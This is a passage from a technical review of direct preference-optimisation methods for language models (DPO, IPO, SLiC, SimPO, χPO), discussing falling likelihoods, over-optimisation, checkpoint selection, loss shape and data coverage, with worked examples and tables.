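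To see whether the fall hurts in practice, Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rates of their summarisation policies against the square root of the negative average implicit reward of held-out preferred answers. The win rate rose at first as these answers lost probability, then declined as they lost more. They concluded that the fall is not necessarily a problem, and is even necessary for improvement. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second is too strong, because under their approximation any change to the policy produces a fall, whether or not the fall helps.

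The approximation also depends on the data. If the preferred answers come from some other distribution p, the average log-ratio is KL(p ‖ π_ref) − KL(p ‖ π), which increases as the policy moves closer to p. In UltraFeedback, other models wrote the answers, so the preferred ones could well become more likely. The argument also doesn't explain OLMo's collapse on No and Never. Fine-tuning had already given No a probability of about 0.85, so its log-probability could rise by at most about 0.16 nats, but that limit doesn't explain a loss of more than 4 nats.

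If the fall in the preferred answers' probability were itself harmful, keeping those answers likely should improve results. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using a closed 7-billion-parameter model and the 35-billion-parameter Command R. They trained the models on UltraFeedback and a larger in-house dataset, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss based on the original SLiC, with six settings for each. They used a closed reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models, then converted the reward differences into win probabilities.

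The best models gave the preferred answers an intermediate likelihood, not the highest. The models with the largest gap between preferred and rejected answers were not the best either. A quadratic in the average log-likelihood of the preferred answers fitted the win probabilities with about 25% less error than a straight line. A quadratic never fits worse than a line, but this improvement is large enough to suggest that win probability does rise and then fall as likelihood increases. When the gaps were largest, DPO and IPO declined after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the single epoch on UltraFeedback.

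Shi and colleagues also trained models with DPO plus a supervised loss on the preferred answers, using several weights for that loss and three values of β. The extra loss hardly changed performance when it hardly changed the likelihood of those answers, and when it raised the likelihood, it could leave performance below the best level. The best likelihood also depends on the task. Models that kept the preferred answers more likely did better on two sets of factual questions, while models with lower likelihoods wrote more varied text, which seemed to help with open-ended prompts up to a point.

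The average probability of the preferred answers is a poor stopping signal because it falls both when a policy improves and when it deteriorates. It also doesn't show which other answers become more likely. Jian and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on correct and incorrect answers to 11 × 12, leaving the model's most likely response out of both groups. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, as intended, but the omitted response also gained probability, which a developer tracking only the training pairs would have missed.

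### Watching the next token

Shi and colleagues propose two signals that come closer to showing where the probability goes. Both use the ten most likely next tokens, so neither requires a judge. One is the entropy of the distribution over these ten tokens, which is high when they have similar probabilities and low when one dominates. The other is the total probability of the ten tokens.

A simplified case with three tokens shows why entropy might reveal over-optimisation. If the next token in a preferred answer has probability 0.7 and two alternatives have 0.2 and 0.1, entropy is 1.56 bits after training evens these out to 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, up from 1.16 bits at the start. If further training moves the preferred token to 0.05 and the alternatives to 0.85 and 0.10, entropy falls to 0.75 bits. The preferred token loses probability throughout, but entropy starts to fall only once an alternative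 becomes dominant.

In the DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose and then fell, often peaking when win probability did. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, and the warning sign was a decline in the total probability of the ten tokens, which meant that the model was choosing unlikely tokens more often. Such models can start mixing languages, for example.

A developer could compute both signals at almost every step, but would need to know which one matters for a given loss. Shi and colleagues suggest stopping when entropy falls below a threshold, but don't give a general value for it. Finding that peaks coincide is also weaker evidence than showing that a rule fixed in advance picks good checkpoints on new models. For now, the signals are better used to decide when to run a proper evaluation than to replace one.

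### Keeping the preferred answer likely

Several methods act on the falling probabilities directly. In DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in 2024, the loss includes a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model:

−log σ(β(h − λ · max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x) / π(y_w|x)))))

The penalty gives different losses to the two cases that DPO, IPO and SLiC score equally. With β = 0.1 and λ = 2, raising the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 nats and lowering the rejected answer's by 3 still gives a loss of 0.474, but lowering them by 5 and 10 nats respectively now gives 0.974. While the penalty applies, the gradient puts 1 + λ times as much weight on raising the preferred answer's log-probability as on lowering the rejected answer's.

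Yan and colleagues' Flex-DPO replaces the single β with separate coefficients for the preferred and rejected answers. With coefficients of 0.1 and 0.08 respectively, lowering both answers' log-probabilities by 10 nats reduces the quantity inside σ by 0.2, so a shared fall now increases the loss. The method beat DPO, IPO and SLiC on the mathematics problems. On poem-writing, reducing the rejected answer's coefficient below 0.08 did not reliably help, and Yan and colleagues suspect that training then starts to resemble supervised fine-tuning.

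Jian and colleagues' Stable Preference Optimization combines DPO with continued supervised training in a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation problem contains another as a constraint. The inner problem fits the model's main weights to good answers, and the outer problem trains small added matrices on the preference pairs. The outer problem also includes the penalty max(0, ‖g_l‖ − ‖g_w‖), where g_l and g_w are the gradients for the rejected and preferred answers. Jian and colleagues say this penalty guards against a rise in the rejected answer's probability. As written, it guards against a fall in the preferred answer's probability, which can only happen when the rejected answer's gradient is longer.

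On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method had the highest accuracy for both models in the main comparison.

| Model | Original | After supervised fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then DPO | Stable Preference Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 36.3% | 44.3% | 35.4% | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5.1% | 50.5% | 49.6% | 54.4% |

DPO undid the entire gain from fine-tuning in the Qwen model, so the method prevented a real failure there. But each result is a single accuracy measured at the end of training on a very small model, and it doesn't show whether the benefit would last over a longer run.

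DPO-Positive and the supervised term in Stable Preference Optimization both help keep the preferred answers in the data likely, but neither controls the probabilities of other answers. A policy can keep every preferred answer likely and still move probability from fair answers to poor ones outside the dataset. Shi and colleagues' results with the supervised loss suggest that strong versions of these remedies may also limit useful changes. The remedies make most sense when the answers in a pair are very similar or the model needs to reproduce exact content, as in mathematics.

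### Loss and accuracy on the pairs

Developers also track the accuracy of the implicit reward, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets a higher reward than the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues compared this accuracy with the win rates of their summarisation policies and found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC. They found a weak positive correlation for IPO, but only because larger models both classified the pairs better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, accuracy and win rate had no visible relationship.

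A positive margin doesn't guarantee that the policy favours the preferred answer. Suppose the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 10 nats higher than the preferred one. A margin of 5 nats counts as correct, but the policy still favours the rejected answer by 5 nats. As Razin and colleagues note, Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO can fail to correct such rankings. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability, is therefore a stricter test, though it still covers only answers that someone else has already written.

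In Rafailov and colleagues' comparison, the training loss did no better than accuracy, partly because the loss depends directly on β. A margin of 5 gives a loss of 0.67 at β = 0.01 and 0.08 at β = 0.5, although the policy has separated the two answers equally well. Runs with different values of β therefore can't be compared by their loss.

Comparing checkpoints from one run avoids this problem. The usual remedy for overfitting is to keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. Barla and colleagues tried this with DPO on UltraFeedback. The checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not have the highest win rate, and higher losses tended to go with better win rates.

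Mislabelled pairs may be one cause of the mismatch, because the loss on them rises as the policy favours the truly better answer more strongly. Suppose that a quarter of the held-out labels are wrong, and that the policy favours the truly better answer in every pair by the same margin, z = βh. The average loss is lowest, at 0.56, when z = log 3, or about 1.1. At z = 3 it is 0.80, which is worse than the 0.69 of an untrained policy, even though the policy still ranks every pair correctly. Barla and colleagues did not test whether label noise caused the mismatch in their runs.

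### Choosing a checkpoint in practice

Many developers train for one epoch, which avoids repeating the data. Shi and colleagues did this, following earlier work, and checked their models every 50 steps so that they could stop early. Quality can decline well before the epoch ends, as it did in some of Shi and colleagues' runs and in Rafailov and colleagues' weakly regularised ones. Shi and colleagues also report that the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron included a supervised loss on the preferred answers. This loss was added to preserve formatting and stop the preferred answers from losing probability, so it does not replace a check on quality.

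Developers can monitor answer quality during training by saving checkpoints, sampling answers from each to a few hundred prompts and having a judge compare them, as researchers already do to draw win-rate curves. Barla and colleagues overstate the difficulty when they argue that early stopping is not an option because nobody can do such monitoring. The process is expensive and its results are noisy, but developers can at least use the falling probabilities, entropy and held-out loss to help decide which checkpoints are worth judging.

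The prompts used to choose a checkpoint should differ from those used to report its quality. When Barla and colleagues compared their method with other remedies for over-optimisation, they used the same benchmark to pick each method's best epoch and to report its win rate. This inflates every method's reported win rate. If five checkpoints are equally good and each measured win rate has an independent error of 1.5 percentage points, the highest of the five will overstate the true win rate by about 1.7 points on average. Re-evaluating the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts removes this bias.

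## Does the shape of the loss function make training more robust?

Choosing the right checkpoint would matter less if the loss stopped falling once the margin was large enough. When all the labels for a pair agree, DPO's logistic loss keeps falling however large the margin becomes. In October 2023, Azar and colleagues identified this as a cause of overfitting and proposed IPO, whose squared loss reaches its minimum at a finite margin.

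### The best margin for a pair

Suppose that a share p of people prefer answer A to answer B, that the labels reflect this share exactly, and that training can set the pair's margin h freely. The average DPO loss is then

−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh)

This is lowest where σ(βh) = p, which gives h = log(p/(1 − p))/β. The same calculation for IPO's squared loss gives h = (2p − 1)/β. SLiC's hinge loss is lowest at h = 1/β for any majority. With β = 0.1, the margins that minimise each loss, in nats, are as follows.

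| Share preferring A | 60% | 80% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.1 | 13.9 | 29.4 | 46.0 | infinite |
| IPO | 2 | 6 | 9 | 9.8 | 10 |
| SLiC | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 or more |

If 80% of people prefer A, DPO's best margin is about 13.9. If only one label is collected and it favours A, the recorded share is 100%, and DPO has no finite best margin at any β. The same change in the recorded share raises IPO's best margin from 6 to 10.

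Azar and colleagues trace the difference to what each method maximises. Their general objective rewards a policy for Ψ(p), where p is the probability that people prefer its answer to one from the data, and subtracts a KL penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO and RLHF correspond to Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). With this function, raising p from 99% to 99.3% increases the reward about as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. The reward is infinite at p = 1, so no KL penalty can outweigh it. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p, so its reward never exceeds 1.

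In principle RLHF has the same flaw, because a reward model that fitted one-sided labels perfectly would need infinite reward differences. Azar and colleagues argue that reward models in practice underfit such labels, partly because developers regularise them, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. DPO loses this accidental protection because it skips the reward model. Label smoothing, which assumes that any label may be wrong, also makes DPO's optimal margin finite.

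### The bandit example

Azar and colleagues illustrate the argument with bandits, problems in which a policy chooses among a few actions without a prompt. In the simplest case there are two actions, people always prefer the first, and the reference policy chooses each half the time. The optimal policy under DPO always chooses the first action, whatever β is. The optimal policy under IPO chooses it with probability σ(1/β), which is 73% at β = 1 and 52% at β = 10.

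They then trained policies on three actions, with one comparison per pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. Each policy had one logit per action and trained for 18,000 steps, and they ran each setting with ten seeds. At every regularisation strength they tried, DPO converged to always choosing a, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when regularisation was strong. Solving IPO's loss for these data gives the following probabilities.

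| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, β = 10 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| IPO, β = 1 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| IPO, β = 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.001 | less than 0.001 |
| DPO, any β | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.1, a common setting for language models, IPO's policy is almost as extreme as DPO's. The example shows that β can restrain IPO, but the effect of a given value depends on the problem. In a language model, where a typical answer might have a probability of e^(−40), a margin of 10 nats still leaves the preferred answer rare.

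In another of their examples, DPO drives the probability of an action that never wins a comparison to zero. They consider this the more common problem in real data, since most answers appear only once or twice. However, the dataset they print for this example can't produce that result. It contains two opposite labels on a and b, whose gradients cancel, and doesn't include c. The argument works if we add one comparison in which c loses to a. DPO then drives c's probability to zero at every β, whereas IPO at β = 1 leaves it at 16%.

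### Comparing the gradients

A gradient descent step pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down with the same weight, −βg′(z), where g is the loss function and z = βh. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives this form for the whole convex family. The weights for the three main losses, divided by β, are as follows.

| Method | Weight | z = 0 | z = 0.5 | z = 2 | z = 3 |
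|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−z) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| IPO | 2(1 − z) | 2 | 1 | −2 | −4 |
| SLiC | 1 if z < 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

As z grows, DPO's weight shrinks but never reaches zero, while SLiC's is zero once z passes 1. IPO's weight becomes negative past 1, so training lowers the preferred answer's probability and raises the rejected one's until the margin returns to its target. Tang and colleagues sort other losses from the classification literature in the same way. The exponential and Savage losses have weights that never reach zero, like DPO's, and a truncated squared loss has a weight that falls to zero, like SLiC's.

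If DPO trained on only one pair, the shrinking weight on that pair's gradient would provide some protection. Once z is large, each further increase of 1 in z takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the last, so an extreme margin would take a very long time to reach. But when a network shares parameters across pairs, updates on other pairs can keep raising the margin after the pair's own gradient has almost vanished.

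The same β also gives different amounts of regularisation under different losses. Tang and colleagues measure the strength of regularisation near the start of training by β|g″(0)/g′(0)|, which is β/2 for DPO and β for IPO. Until the margins grow large, DPO at β = 0.1 therefore behaves roughly like IPO at β = 0.05. If IPO drifts less than DPO at equal β, that is partly because its regularisation is stronger.

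Papers also scale IPO's target margin differently. The tables above use 1/β, but *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) uses 1/(2β), which is Azar and colleagues' 1/(2τ) with the parameter renamed. A setting of 0.1 therefore means a target of 10 nats in some papers and 5 in others.

### Why IPO can still degrade

Like DPO, IPO constrains only the difference between two log-ratios, so both answers in a pair can become much less likely without the loss rising. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's loss has a single minimum, but only if the data can contain every answer that the reference model can give. In a counterexample in their appendix, the reference policy is uniform over three answers and the data contain only the first two. If people always prefer the first, every policy that makes it e^(1/β) times as likely as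 the second minimises the loss. At β = 1, these policies include (0.42, 0.16, 0.42) and (0.0073, 0.0027, 0.99). IPO's finite target for the difference in log-ratios doesn't rule out the second policy, which gives nearly all the probability to an answer nobody has judged.

A small β also sets a large target. At β = 0.01 it is 100 nats, or about 1.7 nats per token when spread evenly over two 30-token summaries. IPO's weight is still 90% of its initial value when the margin reaches 10 nats, so it stays about as steady as DPO's over the range where quality might start to fall. This is consistent with the Pythia experiments, where IPO generally declined less than DPO at the same β but still declined in the smaller models.

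### Curvature and coverage

A policy can have a low loss without giving good answers. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) derived conditions under which a low loss does guarantee that the policy is close to a desirable one. Their benchmark for a desirable policy is the one that minimises the expected loss on every possible pair. For DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences, this is the best KL-regularised policy for the true reward. Their bound on the KL divergence between the benchmark and the trained policy depends on the curvature of the loss and the coverage of the data.

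Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as z moves away from its best value. If the policy's average loss exceeds the benchmark's by ε and the curvature is at least c, the mean squared error in z is at most 2ε/c. The squared loss has a curvature of 2 everywhere. The logistic loss has a curvature of σ(z)σ(−z), which is 0.25 at z = 0, 0.16 where the predicted preference is 80%, and 0.01 where it is 99%.

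For one pair at β = 0.1, an excess IPO loss of 0.01 means that the margin is wrong by 1 nat, whatever share of people prefer the better answer. The same excess in DPO loss allows the margin to be about 4 nats too large if the true share is 80%, and about 18 nats too large if it is 99%. The two losses have different scales, so equal excess losses are not strictly comparable. But as preferences become more one-sided, the same excess loss allows a larger error in the margin with DPO, while the error with IPO stays the same.

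A constant C measures coverage. The squared error on answers that the benchmark policy would give must be at most C times the squared error on answers in the data. A sufficient condition is that no answer is more than C times as likely under the benchmark as in the data. If the benchmark gives some answer half the time and the data contain it 1% of the time, this condition requires C to be at least 50. C can be smaller if what the policy learns from some answers carries over reliably to others. If the data contain no information about the answers the benchmark prefers, C is infinite and greater curvature does not help. Pessimistic methods such as χPO are meant to deal with poor coverage more directly.

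The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the benchmark, but this may not hold for a finite network. Each loss also has its own benchmark. When 99% of people prefer one answer and β = 0.1, the margin is 9.8 nats in IPO's benchmark and 46 nats in DPO's. A tighter bound for IPO means training gets closer to IPO's benchmark, which might be a worse policy than DPO's benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the model of preferences behind the squared loss is less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

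They tested the theory on TL;DR with a 770-million-parameter T5 model fine-tuned on the human summaries. They combined the logistic and squared losses with two ways of computing the margin, one relative to the reference model and one from the policy's probabilities alone. For each loss they tried β = 0.1, 0.5 and 1. They used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare the trained models' summaries with the initial policy's for quality and conciseness.

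All four versions improved at a similar rate at first and peaked at about 2,000 steps. Both logistic versions then collapsed, while both squared versions stayed close to their peak. The log-probabilities of preferred and rejected summaries fell sharply under the logistic loss but only mildly under the squared loss. The margins were very different by the end of training.

| Loss | Margin measured relative to | Average margin (nats) | Curvature |
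|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | reference model | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | nothing | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared | reference model | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | nothing | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The logistic results are for β = 0.1, so a margin of 73 implies that 99.9% of people would prefer the winning summary. Since careful readers of these summaries disagree about a quarter of the time, the policy was far more confident than the data could justify. Azar and colleagues' worry about growing margins therefore applies to a real model. Under the squared loss, the average margin exceeded its target. At β = 0.5, the value Agarwal and colleagues report, the target was 2 nats and the average margin was more than 4 nats.

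Dropping the reference model made the squared-loss policy slightly but consistently worse. With the logistic loss, the version without a reference model was better early on and worse after about 5,000 steps, by which time both versions had collapsed.

The squared loss may be stable because of its finite target or its curvature, and this experiment can't separate the two. SLiC's loss also has a finite target, but it has no curvature except at a single point, and SLiC's performance declined much as DPO's did in the Pythia experiments. This suggests that curvature matters more, although with a small β the hinge loss may have kept widening the margin for too long. The experiment also covers only one small model and one task, and the logistic loss might have held up better with a β above 1.

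### Do the losses differ once each is tuned?

Tang and colleagues tested a wider range of β, from 0.01 to 100, on the same summarisation task. They trained policies with six losses for 20,000 steps at two learning rates, and evaluated them every 2,000 steps. An 11-billion-parameter preference model judged the summaries against those of a fixed policy. With every loss, including the squared one, quality rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The curves looked similar and peaked at similar heights and KL divergences.

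The best β was about 1 for the squared loss and its truncated version, and about 10 for most of the others. When β was small, the policies drifted by similar amounts under all the losses. In a separate comparison on 2,000 summaries, judged by the language model PaLM 2, the losses again reached similar peak performance, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

These results are compatible with those of Agarwal and colleagues, who plotted quality against training time, whereas Tang and colleagues plotted it against distance. A loss can change how far a policy moves in a given number of steps without changing how good its answers are at a given distance. On this reading, the squared loss helps a developer who trains for too long, because the policy slows down near its peak quality. It helps little if the developer stops at the right time, and with a small β it doesn't slow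 the policy soon enough.

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight direct methods after tuning each over at least six values of β and four learning rates. On TL;DR with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, GPT-4o judged 500 summaries from each method against the dataset's own summaries. DPO won 91.2% of comparisons, IPO won 91.4%, and the eight methods ranged from 87.2% to 92.6%. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. Win rates this high also make real differences in quality look smaller.

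Tuning had a much larger effect than switching between tuned losses. The lowest-scoring method, ASFT, originally had no β. Adding one and tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on TL;DR by 43.4 points. Comparing the original version with a tuned DPO would have made ASFT's loss look much worse than it is.

Clearer differences appeared with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on UltraFeedback, and they depended on whether a loss was pairwise or pointwise. Pairwise losses, such as DPO's and IPO's, use only the difference between the two answers' scores, while pointwise losses push the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's down separately. On ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the four pairwise methods scored 19.0% to 21.5% and the four pointwise ones 13.5% to 17.3%. The two groups separated in the same way with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

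This result weakens the case for preventing over-optimisation by fixing the level of each answer's probability. Pointwise losses are sensitive to shifts that move both answers' log-ratios by the same amount, which pairwise losses ignore. One pointwise loss, Cal-DPO, sets a separate target for each answer's log-ratio. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the network's capacity to adjust the average score for each prompt, leaving less for pairs that are hard to rank. Their theory predicts little difference between the two kinds of loss when a task is very easy or very hard for the model, which is roughly what they found. But they compared each method at its best settings, so the extra constraint might still help in a run that continues past its peak.

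### Sensitivity to settings

A method that performs well only at one carefully chosen setting is of limited use to someone who can afford a few runs. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, examined how performance varies across many settings. They introduced LN-DPO, which divides each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

−log σ(β[log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x))/|y_w| − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))/|y_l|])

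They compared it with DPO and with SimPO, which also averages over tokens but has no reference model. All three use the logistic loss. They trained Phi-3 Medium on pairs from the SafeRLHF dataset, tested it on prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, and judged the answers with a separate reward model.

At their best settings the methods had similar scores, with SimPO 2.7% above DPO and LN-DPO 0.3% above it. Both length-normalised methods gave shorter answers than DPO and drifted less. LN-DPO's answers were 16% shorter and its KL divergence was 26% lower, while SimPO's answers were 23% shorter and its KL divergence was 21% lower. So removing the reference model did not by itself make SimPO drift further than DPO, although Ahrabian and colleagues warn that it could at other settings.

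DPO deteriorated more than SimPO away from the best settings. The best DPO model beat the best SimPO model on 47.5% of prompts, but this fell to 44.3% for models at the 75th percentile of each method. Over-optimisation does not seem to be the main reason, because Ahrabian and colleagues report that many DPO runs failed to improve on the supervised model at all.

The choice of settings also affects this comparison. For two 120-token answers, LN-DPO with a given β has the same loss as DPO with β divided by 120. The β values tested for LN-DPO, 1 to 3.5, therefore correspond to about 0.008 to 0.03 in DPO, whereas those tested for DPO ranged from 0.01 to 0.5. DPO may look more sensitive partly because it was tested over a wider range. The comparison also pools results from models trained for one epoch and models trained for three, so it shows little about the effect of longer training.

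### SimPO, KTO and ORPO

SimPO, KTO and ORPO change more than the curve applied to the margin. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and requires the preferred answer to lead by a fixed amount γ:

−log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

Because the loss is still logistic, no finite margin minimises it when every label favours the same answer. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) replaces pairs with individual answers labelled good or bad. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes KTO's loss as asymmetric, following prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses. ORPO adds a supervised loss on the preferred answer to a logistic loss on the two answers' odds, π/(1 − π). It needs neither a reference model nor a separate supervised stage.

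*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), which proposes a rival method called MMPO, reports multi-epoch results for SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO's win rate against the supervised baseline peaked early at about 37% and then fell to between 5% and 20%, and DPO's was very low. Since the baseline was the starting model, a 37% win rate means that SimPO had made the answers worse even at its peak, so the settings probably did not suit it. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, MMPO reached 62% to 67% within two epochs and then fell to between 51% and 54% by the fifth. The experiment suggests that a different objective can delay or reduce the decline, but MMPO still lost most of its advantage over the baseline.

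The evidence on ORPO is mainly about how to train it. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the original single-stage version did best with two epochs, reaching a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Doing the supervised stage first and then training on the odds term alone raised this to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. These results are at the best settings, so they don't show how quickly either version of ORPO declines.

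Comparisons from 2026 have not shown any loss to be clearly best. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents IPO's finite target as a remedy for margins that keep growing on nearly separable data, but says the choice of loss depends on which assumptions fit the data. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that the ranking of algorithms changed with model size.

| Model size | Supervised only | DPO | KTO | SimPO |
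|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 18.4% | 14.4% | 15.3% | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 83.9% | 80.2% | 85.8% |

SimPO ranked last among the 3-billion-parameter models, where it lowered accuracy from its level before training, but first among the 7-billion-parameter models. IPO scored 81.4% at the larger size, between DPO and KTO. Every method scored nearly 60 points or more higher at the larger size, so the differences between losses were small compared with the effect of changing the model. SimPO's change in rank is also a reason for caution about Agarwal and colleagues' result, since their T5 model had fewer than a billion parameters.

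## Do pessimistic objectives prevent the decline?

Changing the loss function adds no information about answers missing from the preference data, so pessimistic methods lower the estimated reward of answers for which there is little data. Suppose one answer has an estimated reward of 0.52 based on two comparisons, and another has 0.50 based on two thousand. Other things being equal, DPO and RLHF would favour the first, while a pessimistic method would favour the second.

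Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that over-optimisation occurs because existing algorithms make poor use of the information in a fixed dataset, rather than because the dataset lacks the information needed to prevent it. They draw on the theory of offline reinforcement learning, where theorists measure gaps in the data with coverage coefficients and pessimism is the standard remedy.

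### What a coverage guarantee means

The coverage coefficient of a policy is

C(π) = average of π(y|x) / π_data(y|x) over answers sampled from π

where π_data is the distribution that produced the answers in the dataset. Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, which make up 0.99 and 0.01 of the data. A policy that always gives the common answer has a coefficient of 1/0.99, or about 1.01. A policy that always gives the rare answer has a coefficient of 100, the worst possible here. A policy that gives each answer half the time has a coefficient of about 25.

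The coefficient C limits how much worse a reward estimate can be on the policy's answers than on the data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the policy's answers is at most √C times the root mean square error on the data. If the estimate is exact for the common answer and wrong by 1 for the rare one, the root mean square error on the data is 0.1. For a policy that always gives the rare answer, the error is 1, which is √100 times as large, the most the bound allows.

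A single-policy guarantee means that, given enough preference pairs, the learned policy will be nearly as good as any chosen comparison policy. The number of pairs required grows in proportion to the comparison policy's coefficient, C. In the two-answer example, nearly matching the policy that always gives the common answer takes about a hundredth of the data needed to nearly match the one that always gives the rare answer. If the reference model generated the data, its coefficient is 1, so the guarantee also means that training will not make the policy much worse than it was at the start.

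An all-policy guarantee requires enough pairs for the largest coefficient of any policy that training could produce. Even if the data cover a good policy well, the learned policy may be poor if they cover some other policy badly. Huang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the performance of DPO and PPO depends on all-policy coverage. Such a guarantee is almost useless for language models, because a policy that always gives one summary with probability e^(−40) under the data distribution has a coefficient of about 10¹⁷.

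A KL penalty is a poor substitute for measuring coverage because the possible reward error can grow faster than the penalty, as best-of-n sampling shows. If the data come from the initial policy, the density n·u^(n−1) gives a coverage coefficient of n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. Going from the best of 16 answers to the best of 1,000 raises the KL divergence about threefold, from 1.8 to 5.9 nats. The coefficient rises from 8 to 500, so the limit on the reward error, which scales with the coefficient's square root, grows almost eightfold.

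### χPO: a penalty that grows with the probability ratio

Huang and colleagues proposed χ²-preference optimisation (χPO), which adds a χ²-divergence penalty to the usual KL penalty. The χ² divergence from the reference model equals (C − 1)/2 when the data come from that model, so penalising it penalises poor coverage directly. χPO keeps the KL penalty because, under a χ² penalty alone, the best policy can give some answers a probability of exactly zero, and the DPO derivation then can't recover their rewards from the policy.

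Let u be the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). Repeating the DPO derivation with the combined penalty replaces log u with u + log u, which gives the loss

−log σ(β[(u_w + log u_w) − (u_l + log u_l)])

The complete algorithm also clips the quantity inside σ to a fixed range. The extra term is negligible when u is small, so the loss behaves like DPO's, but it dominates when u is large. Ignoring normalisation, an answer whose reward divided by β is 5 can become 148 times as likely under DPO, because log 148 is about 5. Under χPO it can become only about 3.7 times as likely, because 3.7 + log 3.7 is also about 5.

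The two-answer example shows both a benefit and a drawback of this caution. Suppose the reference model gives the common answer 99% of the time, that answer has a reward of 0.5, and the rare answer has an estimated reward of 1. With β = 0.1 and normalisation included, the best policies are as follows.

| | Probability of the rare answer | Average reward if its true reward is 0 | Average reward if its true reward is 1 |
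|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| DPO | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| χPO | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

χPO avoids nearly all of the loss if the estimate is wrong, but also gives up most of the gain if the estimate is right.

The theorem for χPO expresses this as a trade-off. Without its constants, the learned policy falls short of a comparison policy by at most about

√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

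where C is the comparison policy's coefficient and ε² is the mean squared error in the estimated reward differences on the data. The error ε² shrinks in proportion to the number of pairs. The term βC is the cost of excessive caution, and ε²/β is the cost of over-optimisation. With C = 2 and ε² = 0.01, the sum is about 0.42 at β = 0.07, but 1.16 at β = 0.01 and 2.15 at β = 1. Choosing the best β requires knowing C, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose it from data.

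The omitted constants are large. One is e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. When R = 3, which is enough for the better of two answers to win 95% of the time, this constant is about 400. The bound is therefore useful for comparing how methods depend on coverage, but not for predicting how many pairs a developer needs.

The theorem also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that when preferences can be cyclic, gaps in the data prevent any algorithm from achieving a single-policy guarantee in general, even if it only has to decide which of two known preference models is correct.

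### What χPO leaves undetermined

In the earlier worked example, the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers change by +2 and −3 nats in the first case, and by −5 and −10 in the second. At β = 0.1, DPO has a loss of 0.474 in both cases, while χPO has a loss of 0.256 in the first and 0.474 in the second. χPO therefore favours raising the preferred answer's log-probability over lowering both, but it adds no penalty when both fall.

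Like DPO's loss, χPO's loss has no term for answers outside the dataset. The proof rules out a large shift towards such answers by assuming that, for every policy training could produce, the implicit rewards of any two answers differ by no more than a fixed amount. This caps the probability ratio of every answer, including those outside the dataset. The clipping in the loss does not enforce the assumption, because it applies only to pairs in the dataset. Huang and colleagues say in the main text that developers can measure and control the bound, but they acknowledge in an appendix that this may be impractical because it would require checking all pairs of answers.

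The extra term is also numerically difficult to handle for whole answers. If an answer's log-probability rises by 20 nats, u is about 500 million. In their experiments, Huang and colleagues therefore used exp(α log u) + γ log u, with a limit on the exponent. They searched over two values each of α and γ. The settings they list imply that five of their six χPO results used α = 1/4, which gives a weaker penalty than the χ² divergence.

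### The summarisation results for χPO

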